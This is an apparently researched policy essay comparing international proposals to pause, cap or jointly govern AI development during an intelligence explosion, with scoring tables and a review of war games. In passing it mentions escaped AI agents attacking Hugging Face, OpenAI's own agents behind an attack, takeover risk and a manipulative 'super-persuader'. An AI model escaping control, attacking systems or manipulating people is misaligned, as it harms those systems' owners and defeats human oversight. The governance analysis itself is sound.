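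In the worked example, a leader with a two-month lead gains only 0.3 points by cheating on a joint pause, so even a small risk of attack would remove the temptation. This supports MacAskill's argument that pausing provides protection, and his preference for an early trigger, before the leader is strong enough to ignore threats.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into war. It also argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They also argue that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one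 and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

These answers are more convincing for attacks on buildings than for attacks on software. Every leading company has good reasons to protect its models from hackers, and MacAskill wants very strong security so that outsiders cannot steal the weights. The same security would make cyber sabotage harder, leaving missiles as the main threat.

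Another danger is that if escaped AI agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face, damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might mistake it for American sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the need for spying, and off-switches that several countries control together, but these would require much the same agreement as a verified pause. They also say that the standoff should not last indefinitely. The threat of sabotage is more useful for bringing the leader to a convention than for replacing one.

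### Abuse of the power to halt

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for halting AI development could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The government could do this without openly exempting the company. It could start the pause just after the company finished a training run, demand safeguards that only that company already had, or let it continue under a secret military contract.

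Existing rules offer little to build on. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined forty legal instruments and found that several, including the White House accord, give no one the power to order a halt. A new law could require any halt to cover every project above the same level of computing power and to expire unless a court or legislature renewed it. The expert panel would also help, because it would keep a president from choosing the starting date to suit a particular company.

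The government's own projects would have to stop too. Foreign inspectors are least likely to see those projects, and a rival that suspected that American military laboratories were exempt would probably keep its own laboratories running.

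## Could the main choices be fixed in advance?

The procedures described so far leave the main choices until the intelligence explosion has begun. Governments could instead write the rules now, which MacAskill considers the most compelling alternative to his convention. Finnveden suggested two short rules in 2024, and two groups of researchers have since developed much longer ones.

### Two simple norms

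Finnveden's first rule, in Forethought's list of project ideas, is a norm against a "first strike". Under this norm, a company or country that started an intelligence explosion alone would gravely violate international norms, because doing so would probably leave every other country powerless. A country could go ahead only if another company or country had already started, or if a majority of other nations agreed that it was in everyone's interest. They might agree because the country had found a way to reassure them, or because they expected someone less responsible to start one if it didn't.

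To apply this norm, someone has to establish that an explosion has started. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could not measure the company's acceleration precisely. A foreign government with less access could honestly conclude that a rival had started one, and the norm would then allow that government to start its own. Read literally, the exception would even allow the US government to start one if an American company had broken the rule.

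The vote is also a problem. At least 97 of the other 192 members of the United Nations would have to agree, and the 97 smallest have less than a twentieth of the world's people. China's objection would count no more than Tuvalu's, but a country that outvoted China would still have to worry about Chinese sabotage.

The second rule is a permanent speed limit on economic and technological growth for the world as a whole, such as five times the 2023 rate. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2023, so the limit would be about 15% a year. At that rate, the economy would double about every five years instead of every 23.

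There is no agreed measure of the speed of technology in general. Economists do agree on how to measure economic growth, but the figures come out late, and an intelligence explosion could advance far inside one company before it affected them. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, AI software progress passes five times today's pace about 15 months after full automation and ten times about two months later. Officials who relied on economic statistics would probably miss the period between those two points.

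Enforcement is harder still, because governments can't directly slow innovation. They would have to ration something it depends on, such as chips or energy, and divide the allowance between countries. A separate 15% limit for each country would penalize a poor country that discovered oil.

Both rules would need the same kind of verification as Finnveden's convention. He also sees some value in promises that nobody could enforce. The US Congress could promise by law that the country would never use powerful AI to violate another country's sovereignty, by force or superhuman persuasion. It could also set a default division of future resources that governments could change only by broad agreement. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but only in public.

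### A halt until it is safe

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 limits things that inspectors can count. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI, but the agreement would restrict the development of anything better:

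- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. This is a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.
- Anyone who trains a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and has to accept monitoring. Smaller training runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
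- Researchers may not work on more capable general AI, or on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. They may still develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

The limits on chips and training are fairly consistent with each other. A small laboratory with 16 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24.

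The ban on research is more controversial, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather do without it. They include it because the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as a run at the upper threshold produces now. If AI made research ten times faster, this would take five months. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

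An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Governments could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect, and Scher and colleagues require only a few of them to consent so that changes can be quick. The drawback is that most members would be bound by limits that two other governments could raise or lower.

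A country that left would face the measures meant for non-members, starting with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Members could add sanctions and, if the country seemed to be building superintelligence, disrupt the work by other means. But it would still have the chips on its territory, so it might build superintelligence before the others could stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping the chips and the factories would give members a decade or more of warning, but they keep both so that people can continue using today's AI.

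They don't expect governments to sign all this at once. Their plan begins with measures to build confidence and share information, as arms control often does, and works up to the full agreement. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China set up in September 2026 are roughly where such a plan would start.

The agreement conflicts with MacAskill's plan over timing. He wants to wait until AI is advanced enough to advise delegates. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains AI that can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Checking how models are used would be much harder and more intrusive. MacAskill's delegates would know more, but they would be trying to stop AI that was already running in data centres.

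### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, takes almost the opposite approach to research. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which governments adopt a set of policies called Plan A. The group recommends these policies and uses the scenario to predict their effects.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Without the deal, AI research would have been fully automated in 2030. With it, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Between those dates the two countries let AI advance by stages, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026):

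| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies stop developing new models, but people keep using the existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | AI advances in steps, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays where it is while researchers work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the limits, if they have confirmed that AI is safe |

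Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the ceiling in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would trace nearly all AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to the other's sites. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models there, and the governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries, which Alexander describes as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

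This is a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85% of the work and the economy doubles every year, so growth is more than six times Finnveden's limit. People who agree that the world should slow down may therefore want very different things.

Plan A also requires "total research transparency". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the companies would publish what happens in their leading training centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices or hidden biases, and dozens of companies around the world could catch up. Companies would also have less reason to look for breakthroughs, because they could not keep them to themselves. The governments would try to make most progress come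 from more computing power, which auditors can see, instead of from better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues would make much of this research illegal, whereas Plan A would publish it online. The choice depends largely on whether someone could discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence with only a few chips. If so, publishing the method would be irreversible, while governments could lift a ban later. Otherwise, openness gives the rest of the world its best chance to check what the companies are doing. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, describes outside audits as a weaker fallback. Audits would be a sensible place to start, because governments could move to publication later but could not undo it.

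### If the deal fails

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that if a slowdown deal let chips accumulate and then collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had made a deal. This risk matters little to someone who already considers disaster almost certain, but a great deal to someone who thinks shortages of computing power would have prevented an explosion without a deal.

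To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the deal lasts. An optimist who puts the risk at 10% without any deal and 50% after a failed deal should accept the deal only if it has at least an 83% chance of lasting. A pessimist who puts those risks at 90% and 99% should accept it even if that chance is only 10%.

Plan A's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the two countries would arrange for each to be able to disable the other's computing power if the deal broke down. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi describes this as a version of the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. In Plan A the two sides agree to be vulnerable, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think they already are.

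The arrangement would remove most of what could set off a conflict, but someone would still have to decide that the deal had failed, perhaps within hours and on ambiguous evidence. The threat may also become less believable over time. In 2030, carrying it out would mainly deprive AI companies of their data centres. By 2035, it would stop machines that do most of the work in both countries, so neither government would want to carry it out over a small violation, and a rival could break the deal a little at a time.

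### Who lifts the limits?

None of these rules makes the final choice about superintelligence. Each leaves that choice to a later date and usually to different people.

| Rule | Who could relax it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No first strike | A majority of other nations | Whatever persuades them that going ahead is in everyone's interest |
| Growth limit | Finnveden does not specify | Finnveden does not specify |
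| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Presumably the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts, and controls on misuse |
| Plan A | The United States and China together, and after about 2040 partly AI itself | Great confidence that AI is fully aligned |

Scher and colleagues describe their conditions as open to debate. They also mention a globally monitored development project, and suggest that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The hardest condition to judge would be the record of success in alignment, because researchers would have achieved it with AI much weaker than superintelligence. The council would have to decide whether the same methods would work on far more capable AI, and experts currently disagree about that.

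Evidence might not determine whether the limits are lifted. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A frightened government could lift the limits even if none of the conditions for doing so had been met.

Plan A would provide better evidence, since researchers would spend years studying AI as capable as the most capable people. But that AI would also do most of the alignment research, so people would rely partly on it to show that its successors were safe. Plan A recognises the human side of this problem and describes possible failures, including regulators who defer to companies and officials who underestimate a risk because they want their own project to succeed.

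Around 2040, aligned AI would take final control of things like nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them in a coup. Elected and other leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander adds that if AI then advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, people should wait. By then, the decision that two presidents postponed in 2029 would depend mostly on AI's judgement.

Postponing the choice still has a large advantage because it changes what happens when people disagree. If MacAskill's convention ends in deadlock, companies resume work after a month, whereas the limits stay if Scher and colleagues' council is deadlocked. Governments could combine the two by adopting limits now and giving a convention the sole power to lift them. Delegates would then only have to decide whether to lift the limits, which would stay in place if time ran out.

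### Would a longer halt be better?

Some critics think Plan A is far too permissive. In the forum thread on *AI 2040*, one reader argued that controlling data centres won't be enough while researchers publish freely, because somebody will probably find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advances, like the American restrictions on radar and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to it if it had enough political support and there were a way to limit the harm.

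Another reader pointed out that secrecy would not make the deal stable. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the efficient method, and either could use it without the other knowing. The first reader conceded this would probably still end in extinction and said the main benefit would be delay.

The frequency of past advances is reasonable evidence of how likely such a method is, but millions of AI researchers would be searching in the 2030s, and nobody has experience of a search on that scale. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that sudden advances that work with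 far less computing power than the leading models use have been rare.

The scenario also sketches alternatives, including "Plan S", a shutdown that some readers hope would last more than 25 years. Kokotajlo calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. One contributor to the project likes a version in which governments restrict chips heavily but let research continue, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. Others would dismantle the chip factories as well. A member of the scenario's team answered that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of legal data centres but could be decisive in a world with hardly any.

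Alexander gives three main reasons not to go slower. First, agreements break down over time. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. Third, governments would miss perhaps 1.5% of chips, which a secret project might use to start an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade.

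The last reason depends on an uncertain number. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading chips, and 1.5% of those would be about 300,000, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the scenario's team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain. If the larger figure is right, both Plan A and a longer halt have less time than their supporters hope.

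Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a halt of decades and shorten it if the problem turns out to be easy. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. Leaving out a fixed end date is the better way to write the rule, because officials would be under pressure to declare AI safe before an agreement expired in, say, 2040, and without a date they could wait for evidence. The agreement could still collapse, though, and the nuclear treaties suggest that governments should expect it to last a few decades at most.

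### Could any cap work?

Other critics doubt that governments would ever agree on a limit. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that governments facing a shared danger can still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects military sites. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

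The scenario answers half of this objection. Alexander says its authors spent a lot of time considering whether China would agree, and find it plausible because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. America agrees because the scenario assumes a wise president. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) compares the result to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. Scher and colleagues admit that their own proposed agreement also lacks political support, but think leaders would act if they understood that there was even a 10% risk of extinction. They may be right, but the leaders who discussed superintelligence in 2026 agreed only to hold further talks.

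Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, attacks Plan A's economics. He considers a key premise absurd and says that readers can reasonably dismiss the whole scenario because of it. That goes too far, because the case for inspecting data centres doesn't depend on an economy that doubles every year. Political support for the plan may depend on such growth, though, because Plan A offers voters enormous wealth in return for patience, and they would have less reason to accept the limits if growth were modest. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks.

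Scher and colleagues also face the objection that keeping track of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that a race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be far worse, and that several governments could share the surveillance powers. The comparison is fair if the alternative is a race, but it is less relevant to milder rules, such as Amodei's waiting periods, which would require much less monitoring.

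*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), by one of the scenario's authors, defends the plan more generally by arguing that nobody has publicly worked through a rival in as much detail, so the rivals' problems are harder to see. But the detail also exposes a difficulty for capability limits. In one reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that it used to make its AI more pleasant to use. India's regulator approves it. Academics then suspect that the AI has also become more intelligent, but standard tests show no improvement, and the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether the company had broken the limit while also dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and each other's companies. A limit on training operations would avoid this dispute,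 because inspectors can count operations, but it would also miss the improvement.

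## What should a good proposal achieve?

A limit that covers every kind of progress will be hard for inspectors to check, so a limit they can check will miss some kinds. Which is better depends on what people want the limit to do. The choice between a convention, a shared project and a treaty also depends on what people want it to achieve. Several researchers have published criteria that can help, but none wrote with all three options in mind.

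### The published criteria

Finnveden, in Forethought's list of project ideas, wants people to ask three questions before they campaign for a norm: whether it could become credible, whether it would do good if it did, and whether partial progress towards it would help or backfire. Most arguments about AI treaties are about whether a treaty would do good. Partial progress gets less attention, but it matters a great deal because no proposal is likely to win every government's support.

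In a passage on threats between countries, Finnveden adds that a good norm should survive if people settle on slightly different versions of it. A pause might not survive if, for example, the United States stopped only its training runs and China thought the pause covered research as well. China would then think the United States was cheating, even though the United States believed it was complying.

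MacAskill's criteria are for an international AGI project. Forethought's text gives them roughly in order of importance:

1. The project is politically feasible.
2. It has at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down, ban dangerous uses and protect the model weights.
3. No single country ends up controlling superintelligence.
4. Countries outside the project gain enough from it that they don't steal the weights or race.
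5. It avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

Although feasibility comes first, he expects most of the benefit to come from the monopoly and from protection against dictatorship, and he recommends the most feasible option that provides both. The monopoly is useful mainly because it gives the developer time, and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A convention or a treaty could also provide time, so a general list of goals should include time rather than a monopoly.

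Parikh sets out three aims in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*: to develop powerful AI safely and securely, keep relations between countries stable, and make sure people consider irreversible actions carefully. He describes the conditions under which each of five broad plans might achieve them.

| Plan | What happens | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | One country gets far ahead and uses its lead to make AI safe | The lead is large or AI is easy to control, secrets spread slowly, and the leader eventually shares the benefits |
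| Relinquishment | Countries stop until safety research catches up | There is a clear trigger, secret development is hard, and there is a safe way to resume |
| Immunization | AI spreads while society builds defences | Defences improve faster than attacks, and progress is gradual |
| Standardization | Inspectors enforce common rules | Enforcement survives a sudden advance by one country, and no uncooperative country is far ahead |
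| Coproduction | Several countries build AI together | Progress is fast enough to keep the group ahead but too slow for one member to take over |

MacAskill's convention is a very short relinquishment, and Intelsat for AGI is a form of coproduction. Parikh's conditions show why no ranking of these plans can hold in all circumstances. For example, a large lead helps dominance but undermines standardization if the leading country won't cooperate. People who disagree about the best plan may disagree only about how far ahead the United States is.

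In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to find criteria that people with very different values could accept. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities a person already has. If someone gives economic equality a weight of X today, and superintelligence would create special circumstances Y, that person should then give equality a weight of f(X), where f depends on Y. Bostrom and colleagues look for functions that move most people's priorities in the same direction.

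Sharing wealth is their clearest example. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. Even a government that cared only slightly about foreigners could then afford to make them rich. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that whether the powerful were generous at all would matter more than how generous they were on average. They also argue that anyone exposed to the risks should get some of the benefits, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI.

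They derive twelve criteria in this way, and several concern how people make decisions. Governments should be able to act quickly, or slow AI down enough for slower procedures to work. They should also be able to take drastic measures if nothing less would prevent a catastrophe. These might include a single world authority, intensive surveillance or the suppression of dangerous research.

This last criterion is hard to reconcile with the claim to neutrality. A libertarian could agree that superintelligence strengthens the case for surveillance and still think surveillance is worse than the risk. The method shows which way priorities should move but not how far, which is what many political disputes are about.

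Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what would happen if a superintelligent system held a limited role in government. He judges it on six dimensions:

- legitimacy
- accountability
- corrigibility, or whether people can correct the system and shut it down
- non-domination, or whether the people it governs can effectively contest what it does
- subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them
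- resilience when something goes wrong.

Rost sorts the failures into three kinds by remedy. Better technology might fix the problems with accountability and corrigibility, and better institutions might fix those with subsidiarity and resilience. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory, because existing theory assumes that people can follow the reasoning of whoever governs them.

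His most useful finding is that safeguards can fail together. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's reasoning can still see the inflation rate and replace the governor. With a superintelligent system, though, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on people's ability to evaluate its work, so losing that ability would damage all three. A convention would leave people in charge, but it could have a milder version of this problem. If delegates relied on one AI system to explain the danger, draft the treaties and check compliance, a single flaw in it could affect all three tasks.

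Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails on any one of six dimensions. That standard is too strict for choosing between imperfect options, and he acknowledges that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six.

### A checklist

The lists overlap enough to reduce them to eight criteria that somebody could check. Each has an observation that would show a proposal failing it:

- Speed: AI reaches another dangerous level between the trigger and the moment the decision takes effect.
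- Information: a company knows about a dangerous ability for weeks before the people deciding hear of it.
- Legitimacy: governments representing most of the world's people reject the procedure itself, before they know what it will decide.
- Resistance to capture: one company, official or government can choose the starting date or the result alone.
- Compliance: a participant can cheat for long enough to gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond.
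- Reversibility: a decision stays in force after most of the people who made it want to change it.
- Partial adoption: the world is in more danger when half the intended participants join than when nobody does.
- Changes of pace: the procedure breaks down if progress is several times faster than expected, or leaves other dangers unattended if progress is slow.

The list leaves out important aims, such as a flourishing future and the good treatment of digital minds, because nobody could check beforehand whether a procedure would achieve them. It also leaves out feasibility, which affects whether governments adopt a proposal but not how well it works once adopted.

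### How the proposals compare

The table assumes that governments have adopted each proposal as written, except in the row on partial adoption. "The convention" refers to MacAskill's version, and "the advance treaties" refers to Plan A and the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| | Convention | Intelsat for AGI | Advance treaties | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Mixed: the pause can start at once, but the treaties still need ratifying | Good: the United States can probably stop training by itself | Good: the limits are already in force | Mixed: a company can stop a system in minutes but may take weeks to decide on a wider pause |
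| Information | Mixed: an expert panel decides when to start, but companies have no duty to give it data | Good: member governments oversee the work directly | Mixed: inspectors can count known chips but may miss hidden ones | Mixed: the company sees most, yet OpenAI took a week to trace an attack to its own agents |
| Legitimacy | Poor: other countries only advise | Mixed: nine founders share the major decisions, but most of humanity has little say | Mixed: two rivals must agree, but other countries mostly follow | Poor: the public has no vote |
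| Resistance to capture | Poor: the United States probably controls the result | Mixed: major decisions need six founders, but the draft treaty omits this test | Mixed: the United States and China check each other but could collude | Poor: the chief executive decides, and only the board can overrule him |
| Compliance | Mixed: a month's pause in large training runs is checkable, but later treaties may depend on goodwill | Mixed: there are kill switches, but half the data centres are in the United States | Mixed: there are inspections and sanctions, but a country could hide chips | Poor: companies can rewrite their own rules |
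| Reversibility | Good: the pause ends unless delegates extend it | Poor: the United States can block new terms after AGI | Good: governments can lift the limits, though Plan A's published research stays public | Mixed: a company can withdraw a model unless it has released the weights |
| Partial adoption | Good: a leader several months ahead can pause alone at little cost | Mixed: the project can start without China, which may then race | Poor: a halt by one superpower helps the other, and a failed deal could leave a faster race | Mixed: a company can act alone but loses ground |
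| Changes of pace | Mixed: it suits an explosion lasting months or a few years | Mixed: the project can slow down, but five years of interim terms may be too long | Good: the limits hold at any speed, though waiting costs more if the danger is distant | Poor: Anthropic's tests can be six months apart |

Some of these judgements are close. Intelsat for AGI gets a good mark for information only if the companies it hires report honestly to the board. The convention's mark for partial adoption would fall to mixed if the American lead were two months.

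Rost's distinction between kinds of failure applies here too, because some poor marks would be much easier to improve than others. Dividing the appointments to the expert panel would make the convention harder to capture, and an automatic cut in the American share would make Intelsat for AGI more reversible. The treaties' poor mark for partial adoption is harder to fix, because a halt can't work if China or the United States stays out, however the treaty is drafted. A company could publish more and test more often, but it would still be making decisions for people who never chose it.

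### Speed against legitimacy

Consulting more people takes longer. If progress were ten times faster than today, a 60-day consultation would allow 20 months of progress at today's pace. Bostrom and colleagues' alternative is to slow AI down so that slower procedures can work. This would make later decisions more legitimate, but someone has to order the slowdown before the consultation starts. That decision has to be quick, so only a few people can make it, which makes it less legitimate than the decisions that follow.

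Countries could agree years ahead on who may order a pause, which would give the order some legitimacy. They could also let the decision-makers act first and hear objections afterwards. Rost describes a related arrangement in the European Union, where national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law takes over matters they should handle themselves. If the objections reach a third of the votes, the European Commission must review the draft. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments reached that threshold for the first time, over a draft on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission said its reason was that the draft lacked support among governments, so the parliaments may have had less influence than the withdrawal suggests.

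If progress ran at ten times today's pace, an eight-week objection period would allow as much progress as 80 weeks do now. That is acceptable for a pause, which governments can end if the objections are good. An objection period would be useless after publishing a dangerous model's weights, because anyone could already have copied them. Irreversible decisions therefore need consent first, even when that makes them slow.

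Consent may also become less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that an agreement should perhaps count only if each person had their own qualified AI adviser. Without such advisers, a convention could reach a fast, unanimous agreement because the leading country's AI had persuaded everyone. Checking the advisers would take time, so there would still be some conflict between speed and meaningful consent.

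### The power to halt

Anyone who can stop dangerous AI research can also stop a rival's useful research. Rost gives the example of Roman dictators, whom the Senate appointed in emergencies for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the system worked because a dictator who refused to leave would have faced consequences from people he still depended on. Where such pressure is weak, emergency powers tend to expand and outlast the emergency.

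Sharing the power helps, but how much depends on how clear the evidence is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine governments share the power to halt AI development and judge independently. In a given year, each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse that power. When a danger is real, each has a 90% chance of recognising it if the evidence is clear and a 50% chance if the evidence is ambiguous.

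| Governments needed for a halt | Chance of halting a clear danger | Chance of halting an ambiguous danger | Chance of misuse in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 61% |
| Three | Almost 100% | 91% | 5% |
| Six | 99% | 25% | Less than 0.01% |

Requiring six governments to agree works very well when the evidence is clear, and the conflict almost disappears. But the same rule misses three out of four dangers when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it will be, at least at first. Requiring three governments catches most dangers, but a 5% chance of misuse each year adds up to about 42% over a decade.

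A compromise would let three governments order a halt of a few weeks and require six to renew it. This would reduce the damage from misuse, but a few weeks might be all a favoured company needed to catch up. The rule requiring six governments would also be less safe than it appears in the table, because real governments would not judge independently. For example, several might overlook a danger because they relied on the same faulty report.

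Giving nobody the power to halt AI development would prevent misuse of that power, but it would also leave nobody able to act on a warning. Short terms, published reasons and shared decisions can make the power less dangerous, but people will always have a reason to seize a power strong enough to stop a determined company.

### Feasibility first or last

If each "good" in the comparison table is worth two points, each "mixed" one and each "poor" none, the advance treaties get 10 points out of 16, Intelsat for AGI 9, the convention 8 and company practice 4. This ranking considers feasibility last, and only to break ties. Giving every criterion equal weight is arbitrary, and one changed judgement could reorder the top three, but company practice would stay last under most reasonable weights.

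Ranking the proposals by feasibility first reverses their order, because those that do best on the other criteria also require the most from powerful governments. Company practice already exists. The convention would require a month from the United States, Intelsat for AGI would require it to share some control for years, and the treaties would require the United States and China to limit their most valuable industry.

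All three new proposals would currently fail a strict feasibility test. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists American aims for November's talks with China, none of which would stop anyone from training a model. The talks are also slow. According to Berkowitz, the White House said in September only that the new dialogue would meet by November.

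But feasibility can change. MacAskill expects the United States to make much larger sacrifices if its leaders come to believe that an intelligence explosion is a real possibility. In January 2026, he thought they were more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. Some people's support also depends on what others do. The Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too. If many people hold that view, a proposal could look impossible until shortly before it succeeded.

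Treating feasibility as a probability is therefore better than putting it first or last. Compared with company practice, the treaties gain 6 points and the convention gains 4. Campaigning for the convention is the better choice if governments are more than one and a half times as likely to adopt it as the treaties. With a 10% chance for the convention and 4% for the treaties, for example, the expected gains are 0.40 and 0.24 points. A treaty could also collapse and leave a faster race, which counts further against the treaties.

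The points treat all improvements as comparable, though, which people who consider AI takeover almost certain would not accept. They would see very little value in a well-run month of talks that ended with companies resuming work, and might prefer even a small chance of a long halt. People who think takeover is unlikely but worry about dictatorship would give more weight to resistance to capture, and the convention does badly on that until someone changes who controls it.

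## How can a proposal be tested before it is needed?

The comparison above relies on judgements about procedures that nobody has used. People could check some of these judgements before a real crisis. The usual method is a tabletop exercise, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis. Chan and colleagues want countries to run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They cite three existing series: the game Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise, and the crisis simulations of RAND, an American research organisation.

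### What people have rehearsed

The simulation game Intelligence Rising has the best-documented record. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies, compete to build AI that would transform society. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions in its own words and decides which AI technologies to research. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked on AI or AI policy or were training to do so.

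Several patterns recurred across the games. Companies told governments that safety came first but often neglected it internally. Governments reacted slowly. Teams stole each other's model weights and research secrets, and several often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one team was clearly ahead, the others often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Players found it hard to agree to slow down, and deception was common when they did agree. Nearly all the good outcomes required rivals to coordinate.

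Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge large caveats to these results. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on every action and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so the evidence about the other 26 depends largely on memory. They also report that running the games made them more worried about a war over AI. But a war breaks out in the game partly because a facilitator rules that it does, so they were partly learning from their own decisions.

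The AI Futures Project used about 25 exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion. Players take roles such as the American president or the head of the leading AI company, and one player speaks for the AI systems. The AI role is a useful addition, because in Intelligence Rising the facilitator decides how safe an advanced system turns out to be. But the project has published far more about the scenario than about the games, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often players reached an agreement or kept it.

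RAND's Infinite Potential series is the largest. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 exercises and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, across nine scenarios. That is about six runs per scenario, with 13 or 14 players in each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

An exercise takes two hours, and players need no preparation. They usually play the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The officials discuss options from their staffs and recommend what the president should do. Then the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they advise again.

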